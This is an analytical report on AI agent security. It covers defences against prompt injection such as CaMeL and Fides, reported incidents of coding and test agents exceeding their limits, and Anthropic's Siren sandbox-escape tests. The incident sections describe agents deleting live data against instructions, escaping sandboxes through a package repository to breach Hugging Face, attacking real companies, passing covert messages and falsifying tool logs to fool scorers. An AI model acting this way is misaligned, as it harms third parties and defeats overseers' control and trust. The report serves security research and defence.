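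Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used no security policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. The benefit was largest for GPT-4.1, where the attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. Without CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, and only 1.5% of attacks on Fable 5 did.

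For these two models, the benchmark results do little to justify using CaMeL, which lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by an average of 13.4 points. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale tests in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. The reason to use CaMeL is therefore its guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet. The drop in scores tended to be smaller for stronger models, which write better programs.

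Fides completes fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, and the loss is easy to underestimate. Costa and colleagues report a loss of only 6.3%, but they measured this with OpenAI's o1 model and the policy checks turned off. With GPT-4o and the checks on, completion fell from 75% to 59% in the office environment and from 93% to 48% in Slack. For anyone who needs the guarantee, the fair comparison is with an ordinary agent under the same checks, which completed about 42% of tasks on average. Fides completed about 8 points more, and 16 points more when both used o1.

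Some of Fides's failures were intentional. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

The absence of successful attacks also needs some qualification, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. A real mail system has no list of the fields attackers will use, so the test measured how well Fides enforces correct labels, not how well anyone would choose them. Costa and colleagues also did not count attacks that changed only text or used actions the policies allowed.

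Later tests found similar drawbacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran CaMeL and a system called DRIFT on newer models. Attacks usually succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the agents usually completed fewer than 60% of ordinary tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, partly because writing a program takes more text than choosing a tool.

### Agents without well-defined tools

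AgentDojo's tools have clear names and separate arguments, such as a recipient and a message, whereas a coding agent often has a single shell tool whose argument can be any command.

*INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through a shell, and tested both with five models on 200 combinations of attack and task. In nine of the ten comparisons, the attack rate with the defence couldn't be clearly distinguished from the rate without it. Progent also cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which *INFUSE* measured completion. The CaMeL-style control caused a smaller drop. These results apply only to the adapted versions, but they are a reason for caution in the bug-fix task, which relies on a shell.

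Browser and desktop agents have the same problem, because their only actions may be clicks and keystrokes. Shi and colleagues don't cover agents that use graphical interfaces, but suggest that a future policy could limit clicks to one region of the screen. Such a policy could keep an agent inside a mail program, for example, but wouldn't restrict who the agent could email.

One solution is to instead check the requests that a browser sends to a website, as ceLLMate does, a system described by Christodorescu and colleagues. No matter how the agent fills in a payment form, the resulting request has to identify the payment in a format the website can process. ceLLMate depends on the website's developers to explain what each request means, and desktop programs may not send any such requests for it to check.

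### Who writes the rules and labels

Each system depends on somebody writing suitable rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. On ASB, most of Progent's failures involved hostile tools with names and descriptions much like those of useful ones. The model that wrote the policy allowed these tools, while rules written by people who knew which tools to trust stopped every attack.

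An organisation can write standing rules for Progent that the rules for a particular task can't override, such as a ban on sending customer data outside the company. Writing these is probably the best use of an expert's time, because one rule covers many requests. But a standing rule can't specify which recipient a user wants for a given message.

CaMeL needs detailed descriptions of the tools, because its planner writes code to process their results before receiving any. Fides needs a label for every source. A label that takes an email's readers from its address lines is only a guess, since somebody may have shared the email more widely. Costa and colleagues suggest that a company could use an injection detector to upgrade some documents from untrusted to trusted, but warn that this weakens the guarantee. If the detector misses an attack, Fides will treat the malicious document as trusted.

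### Labels that spread

Combining data can only make labels stricter. After the agent has read enough documents, almost everything it writes may be labeled untrusted and readable only by the user. Researchers call this label creep.

Language models make the spread of labels worse because software can't easily determine which parts of the input affected the output. If an agent reads nine trusted emails and one untrusted one, its answer might depend only on the trusted nine, but a cautious system has to label the answer untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

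*Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested Fides and found that it flagged 94 of 140 cases in which the untrusted source hadn't affected the action. Fides also missed 23 of 40 cases in which the source had affected the action only indirectly, a kind of influence it isn't designed to track. The competing system did much better, but its own developers had designed the benchmark.

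Dividing work among agents can slow label creep. For example, one agent could read strangers' emails while another, which never receives their contents, handles the calendar. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines how the number of agents, their arrangement and their tools affect the burden of enforcement, since administrators can change all three. But each additional agent creates another boundary of the kind where CaMeL failed, so labels have to stay attached to data as it passes between agents.

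Another option is to measure how much information an output carries about each source, rather than marking the output as affected or unaffected. This would let more useful work through, but somebody would have to decide how much influence is acceptable. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that cautious tracking may make agents unusable without safe, automatic rules for relaxing labels.

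### Exceptions to the labels

Systems that use labels allow two kinds of exception. *Declassification* permits the release of restricted data, and *endorsement* permits untrusted data to affect a protected decision. The office worker needs a declassification if her manager didn't receive all the emails in the summary.

Fides can make an endorsement safer by limiting the form of an answer. Suppose the user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any of her emails requests a meeting. The separate model reads the emails and returns only yes or no, so its answer can't carry a new instruction. A policy can then let the main model read the answer and create the event.

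A yes-or-no answer can still determine an important decision. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a system queries a source to check whether a draft is approved for external release. The answer contains very little information, but a false "yes" releases the document. Restricting the format prevents the source from inserting extra instructions, but it doesn't establish that the source has the right to approve the release.

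A person can decide on exceptions instead. This preserves human judgment where the rules are inadequate, but it brings back the approval prompts that these systems were meant to reduce.

### Evidence and authority

Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent choose among permitted actions from information that is allowed to change which actions are permitted. Suppose a user allows an agent to send a report to the company's contact at a partner firm. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, which is *evidence* about who the permitted recipient is. The agent then reads a document containing an instruction to send a copy to Bob. Following it would add a recipient, which requires *authority* that the document doesn't have.

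The distinction holds even when the source is honest. Bob may really need the report, and the document may come from a colleague the user trusts. The document would then be good evidence that Bob wants a copy, but the colleague might still have no right to release the report. A single "trusted" label can't express this, because people can be reliable about facts without being entitled to make a decision.

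A user can delegate some of this authority in advance. For example, she can tell the agent to follow her manager's task list, but only for calendar changes and internal messages. The manager's instructions then help the agent choose among actions the user has already authorized. If the list includes a payment, the agent needs new approval.

Labels that track where data came from record what may have influenced an action, but somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is correct. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes influence from support. A false entry in an agent's memory, for example, can cause an action without giving any good reason for it.

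Progent's comparison of policies has the same limitation. Progent sends expansions for approval but applies narrower policies automatically. In the to-do example, the user has approved posting on Slack, and the agent then looks up her Slack name and limits the rule to that recipient. If the lookup returned an attacker's name, the new rule would still be narrower than the old one, so the solver would correctly accept it and the agent could send the summary to the attacker. The remedy is to accept the name only from specified sources, such as an authenticated company directory.

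When agents summarise a document, they can lose track of who supplied each statement and what it may be used for. For example, a document may contain a sales figure from one person and permission to publish it from another. If an agent condenses both into "the figure is ready to publish", the next agent can't tell who gave permission or what it covered. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each statement to its source and recording which decisions that source may influence.

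## Incidents in which agents went past their limits

CaMeL and Fides are research systems. Most people instead run agents under their own accounts, with permission rules and sometimes a sandbox, and many have publicly described what happened when those limits failed. Agents run by AI companies have also left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

### Damage to users' files

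*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a paper by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research, analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 are bug reports on GitHub. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They defined the categories by analysing 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

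| Source of the fault | Reports | Common forms |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | Wrong goal (76), instructions not followed (56), actions beyond the task's scope (50), prompt injection (21) |
| The harness | 218 | Fixed policies that didn't suit the task (130), shell commands that avoided the rules for built-in tools (77), filters that checked a command's text but not its effect (52) |
| The user | 105 | Automatic approval of everything (80), approval of a prompt that didn't reveal the effect (31) |

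A report can involve several causes, so the counts overlap. The harness total also includes weaknesses that had done no harm yet, so it doesn't mean that harnesses caused three quarters of the damage.

Prompt injection accounts for only 21 reports. Far more often, the agent made a mistake in ordinary work. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In 28 reports, the harness dropped the user's instruction when it shortened the conversation, which a better model couldn't have prevented. Users' choices also mattered. One person turned off Cursor's protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In late 2025, a user of Google's Antigravity reported that it had erased a whole drive after he asked it to clear a project's cache.

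Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. A sandbox might have prevented much of that harm, but not the harm inside the project. In cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered the data, some or all of it was permanently lost 40% of the time. In cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time and gave a false account, such as invented test results, 11% of the time.

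These reports can't establish how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions caused no damage. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each. The figure of 83% for users who noticed the harm immediately is probably too high, since people rarely report damage they haven't noticed.

### A deleted database and a disputed bug fix

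In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts programming tools. He told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin wrote that the agent also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

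Lemkin's limit existed only as an instruction. The agent had permission to delete the database, so no software outside the model blocked the command. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own mistake is also generated text and is weak evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

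Separate databases wouldn't help if the agent's error is in the code it was supposed to write. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) relays a complaint from Keeper, a matchmaking company. In October 2026, Keeper's head of machine learning told Claude to keep all of members' stated preferences about looks, including skin tone, unless a preference hurt accuracy. According to Keeper, one of Claude's subagents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait", another added skin tone to that category, and an agent fixing the code deleted the skin-tone preferences. A reviewing agent had recommended leaving the decision to a person. About 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

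Anthropic disputes the claim of sabotage, and the evidence comes from one side. A Keeper engineer compiled the timeline from work logs, and a Google model summarised it after the chief executive asked that model to look for sabotage by Claude. If the logs are accurate, they show that the agents acted against an instruction, but not that the agents intended to deceive anyone.

### The Hugging Face breach

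In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to develop a working attack. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. It turned off some of the safeguards that its products have, to measure what the models could do without them.

Each agent was sandboxed in its own container, with no direct route to the internet and no approved way to contact the other agents. The agents could install software only from a shared internal package repository, but the access they needed to install packages also let them leave messages there for one another. Some then used previously unknown flaws in the repository to reach the internet, where they found credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They combined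 these credentials with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to gain much wider access.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data. Along the way they used an account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and broke into an application that a customer ran on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

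OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- In May, agents in training began leaving messages in the repository, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed both.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the repository had crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They withdrew the shared credential from new work and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed two days later.
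- On 8 July, agents found a new way to leave messages and reached the internet again.

The monitoring produced alerts, but the people who received them didn't recognise how serious the activity was. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

### Why hundreds of agents joined in

At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' behaviour. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began.

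Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included some tasks in which the stated weakness doesn't allow an attack. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had solved. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

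Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent took control of part of the underlying machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

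The text the agents wrote before each action gives some evidence of how they understood the situation. METR read this reasoning and found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group and because they tended to help other agents. Fortune (2026) reported instead that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who had worked on the company's analysis and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may be right that the agents did not want to cause damage, but their reasoning is better evidence of whether they recognised that the attack was out of bounds.

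OpenAI and METR also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find the solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the correct answers, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR understood that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers without attacking anyone.

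That mistaken assumption led many agents to look for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found altered tool results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, about 7%. The alterations it saw were small tests, and the agents said they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. But OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave METR.

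OpenAI argues that its product safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness that Codex normally uses cut the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task by more than 99%. Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These results are encouraging for people who use Codex, but OpenAI ran the experiments itself, after it knew what to look for. The results also don't make it safer to test a model with those safeguards turned off.

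### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that the review had missed some runs. The missed runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in September. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

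All four incidents arose in exercises where the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company called Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic also did not specify in the prompt which systems the model was allowed to attack.

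| Model | What it attacked | What its reasoning stated | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company whose name matched the fictional target's | The company was real but part of the exercise | It took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The public registry of Python packages, where it published a harmful package | The internet was simulated | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used one company's credentials to enter its live database |
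| An internal research model | An unrelated company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | The internet was a replica, until it recognised that the target was real and stopped | It gained unauthorized access |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems, after it had been unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment | It gained unauthorized access |

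Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The review counted every run where access was possible, whether or not the model discovered it, so this rate doesn't measure how often a model will misuse an open connection.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It argued that the models had received false information and had reasonably assumed that real systems were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

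The evidence against Mythos 5 is the most detailed. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence but mostly explained it away or ignored it.

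Anthropic also restarted the run from a point just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of attempts, up from about 11%, but it went outside its sandbox about as often as before. It abandoned its original route every time only when it was told unmistakably that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of attempts, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

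A reminder to stay within the task also worked, but its effect weakened within a few turns. The model stopped in 90% of attempts when the reminder was the last thing in the conversation, and in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This is a serious weakness for any limit that depends on an instruction, because an agent may take hundreds of steps after reading it.

These experiments have two limitations. The restarted runs already contained missteps, which may have encouraged the model to continue, and other models graded most of the results. Anthropic describes the problem as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, meaning that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic didn't find that the model was knowingly dishonest.

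Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but almost never questioned whether the attack was allowed. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model stopped by itself, which Anthropic at first treated as a hopeful sign. But when Anthropic restarted that run, the model usually continued its attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

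The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the incidents came from a problem in the supply of test environments rather than four independent model failures. This reasonably explains how the models reached the internet, since one supplier built all four tests, but not why they kept going after seeing evidence that their targets were real.

Anthropic then checked which safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied closely. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. That failure supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from the auto mode classifier.

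Other developers and testers have had similar incidents. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) lists one involving Meta's Muse Spark among those that exposed weak test environments and access controls. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a filter on internet host names and sent a query to an outside chatbot. Mythos 5 also attacked a real software project during a test by AISI, though Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

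### Which limits failed

| Case | Instruction | Network limit | Credentials | The model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Clear, but the only limit | Not involved | Allowed the agent to delete live data | It ignored the instruction |
| Keeper, by its own account | Clear | Not involved | Not involved | It removed preferences it had been told to keep |
| Hugging Face | Many tasks were impossible | Agents got around it through a service they were allowed to use | Agents shared one inside OpenAI and found others exposed in public | They joined an attack they recognised as out of bounds |
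| Anthropic's four incidents | Falsely stated that there was no internet access, and set no limits on targets | Open by mistake | Some victims had weak passwords or leaked credentials | Most runs continued despite signs that the targets were real |

The model made a bad choice in every row, but the first remedy is usually to restrict its access rather than to train it better. A database credential without delete permission would have protected Lemkin's data, and a closed network would have kept Anthropic's models away from strangers' systems, whatever the models chose. Anthropic also thinks a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Keeper's complaint is the exception, because only the model's judgment or a person's review could have kept the preferences in the code.

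The Hugging Face breach was harder to prevent, because OpenAI did have a network limit and the agents found previously unknown flaws in the one service that had to stay reachable. OpenAI concluded that it needs several independent controls, so that one flaw doesn't defeat all of them. In its initial response, it also required these workloads to run in small virtual machines and removed the package repository from the test environment.

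### What independent investigators confirmed

Outside researchers have checked only part of these accounts. METR confirmed how the agents communicated, how many joined the attack and what reasons they gave. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, including classifiers built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the breach. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that the report lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

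METR did not examine how much of Hugging Face's system the agents had compromised, the warnings in May or OpenAI's response. OpenAI is the main source on those points, and it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings. Hugging Face's evidence supports part of the account. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and had blamed an AI agent system before anyone knew whose it was. OpenAI and Hugging Face later matched the stolen credentials.

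Most of what is known about Anthropic's incidents still comes from Anthropic. Two of the three organisations in the July disclosure hadn't noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, and at the time Anthropic hadn't yet reached the third. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check that case, and has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic covers the company's research work and is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

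The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. At OpenAI, METR's researchers could read what the main model in the Hugging Face attack had written but couldn't run it to test why it had acted as it did.

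## Tests of whether agents respect a boundary they could cross

Incident reports leave out the occasions when an agent could have crossed a boundary but didn't. Anthropic and others have therefore begun to deliberately give agents chances to cross one and count how often they do.

### Ability and choice

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's capability to take an action from its propensity to take it in the conditions where it will work. SandboxEscapeBench measures capability, since Marchand and colleagues told each model to get out of its container. A model that does well on such a test may still stay inside its sandbox during ordinary work, and one that does badly may be willing to escape but lack the skill.

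Suppose f is the chance that an agent finds a usable flaw during a task, and c is the chance that it goes through the flaw once it has found it. The chance of an escape is then

f × c.

The value of c hardly affects the outcome when f is close to zero, but determines it almost entirely as f approaches 1. f and c aren't fully independent, because an agent inclined to leave will also search harder for a way out.

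In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), Anthropic researcher Darya Kaviani argues that models will keep finding unknown weaknesses even as companies strengthen their systems. Patches fix only known flaws, so what an agent does when it finds an unknown one becomes more important.

### How Siren works

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of whether agents respect a boundary they could cross. The researchers gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish.

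According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the researchers built 26 sandboxes from five common tools, including Docker containers. Each sandbox has a configuration mistake or known flaw that is easy to find, so the result depends much more on the model's choice than on its skill. The tasks are ordinary system maintenance, and some cannot be finished from inside the sandbox. A model that leaves can find a file, a credential or an imitation web service.

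The researchers combined these parts into more than 1,700 scenarios and added text to tempt the model to leave the sandbox. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that the text might ask for a thorough search, stress the stakes or add urgency, but it never gives permission to leave. Claude wrote and tested these passages, and AI judges threw out any that were unrealistic or authorized an exit. A second sandbox, cut off from the outside world, surrounds the weakened one so that an escape does no harm.

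Siren records three things:

- *Reaching outside* means that the model looked at something beyond the sandbox or tried to access it.
- *Use* means that it used what it found there.
- *Misaligned use* means that it did so in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows.

The separate measures help because an agent can look outside the boundary for innocent reasons. It may not realise that a folder is off limits, or it may be trying to work out why a command failed. Those reasons explain less well why an agent would use somebody else's password. Clubic reports that in a typical case of misaligned use, the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, convinced that its task allows this. The researchers take this overreach as a sign that the model puts its task ahead of security.

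### How often the models crossed

The researchers tested six Claude models without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. The four most recent models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate of misaligned use was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

So when a recent model reached outside the sandbox, it went on to misuse something roughly 2% to 8% of the time. Some news reports confused reaching outside with misuse. For example, the Russian article *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) gives 0.6% to 1.6% as the rate at which recent models tried to leave the sandbox, but the true rate was at least 13 times higher.

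If each model went through about 1,700 scenarios once, 25.8% corresponds to about 440 cases of misaligned use and 0.6% to about 10. The improvement since Mythos 5 is much too large to be chance. The ranking of the four recent models is less certain, because it depends on a few dozen cases at most and many scenarios share a sandbox.

Anthropic cautions that these rates aren't estimates for real use. Every Siren scenario contains a flaw and a lure, and most real tasks have neither. The comparison between models is more informative than any single percentage, though it covers only one company's models.

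### Stating the rules

The Decoder reported that, after its real breaches, Anthropic suggested that a prompt stating which systems were in scope might have prevented all of them. Siren provides better evidence. The researchers added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before the user's request. The rules forbid the agent to read the host machine's files outside its workspace, use credentials unrelated to its task or send data to unapproved destinations. They also require it to stop and report when it needs access it doesn't have.

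With this text, the models reached outside the boundary 68% to 96% less often, and the recent ones did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. Much of their earlier behaviour therefore looks like uncertainty about where the boundary was or whether anyone cared about it.

Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios, after a drop of at least 68% from what must have been roughly three quarters. Uncertainty about the rules explains only part of the problem for that model, which also published the harmful Python package.

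A developer can write such a description in a few minutes, so it is worth having even for a model that mostly behaves well. But it is still an instruction and has the same weaknesses as any other. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns, and the Siren results don't establish how well six rules work after several hundred turns.

### A way to report a flaw

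The researchers also gave the models a tool for reporting a flaw to the people who run the sandbox. This tool alone lowered the rate of reaching outside by 7 to 33 percentage points. A second tool let a model check whether another model had already reported the flaw. With both tools, the recent models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios.

These tools probably help because they give the agent something acceptable to do when it can't finish. Without them, an agent with an impossible task can only give up or find another route. The reports could also help engineers repair the sandbox, if somebody reads and understands them. At OpenAI, staff received warnings before the Hugging Face breach and let the test continue.

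The last measure was auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check on actions. When the researchers replayed the episodes of misaligned use, its classifier blocked the first command aimed at the lure 96% to 100% of the time. They had tuned it on those same episodes, so it may do worse on new ones. They tested it only on shell commands.

With the rules, the reporting tools and auto mode together, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. However, two models' completion rates fell by about nine percentage points on tasks they could have finished inside the sandbox. Anthropic still tells users to configure and patch the sandbox properly, because these measures only make an escape less likely.

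### Models that suspect a test

In their reasoning, the models often raised the possibility that Siren was a test. The four recent models did so in 43% to 67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 the highest, and the two older models did so in 29% and 36%. The models that misbehaved least were also the most likely to suspect a test, and Anthropic can't tell whether suspicion kept them within the boundary or whether training produced both the suspicion and the better behavior.

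Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, and they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, against 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model is more careful when it suspects a test, which would make Siren underestimate how often it would misbehave in real work.

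The difference seems to depend on what a model thinks the test is for. Models that correctly guessed it measured respect for warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought it measured resistance to prompt injection succeeded in 22.8%. The mistake makes some sense, because a warning in a file can look like an injected instruction, which a well-trained agent should ignore. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

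According to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты*, O'Rahilly said that other experiments at Anthropic similarly suggested Claude may keep to limits better when it believes a situation is real. The Mythos 5 replays don't support this very well, because that model went outside its sandbox about as often after acknowledging that the target might be real.

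A test by an outside researcher suggests the opposite for a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one environment, took a couple of days and didn't involve leaving a sandbox, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, it shows why a result for one generation of models may not apply to the next.

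By Anthropic's own measure, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company's published assessment of the model gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because the frequency alone is of limited use to someone deciding how far to trust a test result.

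### Tests closer to real work

One remedy is to make the test harder to recognise. UK AISI built a tool that simulates a model's working environment, and found that models couldn't reliably tell real tasks run through it from the original records. AISI used safety scenarios, which models could still recognise to some extent, to test whether three Anthropic models would sabotage research at an AI company. None did, but the newest of the three was a preview of Opus 4.5, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

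Another approach is to give agents access to the real internet. AISI did this in July 2026 and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is about 8% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 14% if the runs were independent. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the problem isn't confined to one developer.

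This percentage isn't comparable with Siren's. Siren counts scenarios with a planted lure, while AISI counted runs in which an agent did something unsanctioned online. In the live runs, an agent that oversteps may also affect somebody who never agreed to take part, a risk that Siren avoids.

OpenAI also searches for this behaviour with auditing agents that are given a large amount of computing power. According to Infobae, these agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that stood in their way, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user. An audit like this is good at discovering what can go wrong, but it can't establish how often, since the auditor keeps searching until it finds something.

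### Training restraint or relying on enforcement

One response to these results is to train models not to cross a boundary even when they can. The best evidence that this works is the fall in misaligned use from 25.8% to about 1% over a few releases. Anthropic had added examples of good behaviour to its training data, and exercises in which the model practised staying within limits. According to ETV Bharat, O'Rahilly thinks this could be a main reason for the improvement. But Anthropic says it can't account for all of the change, especially in Mythos 5.2. A company that doesn't know why a model improved can't be confident that the next one will keep the improvement.

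Restraint also keeps an agent from exploiting flaws that no engineer has found, like those in OpenAI's package repository. Enforcement depends on people to maintain it, and they don't always do so. Green (2026) points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI's staff later rebuilt the repository's server without patching another flaw that had been public for weeks.

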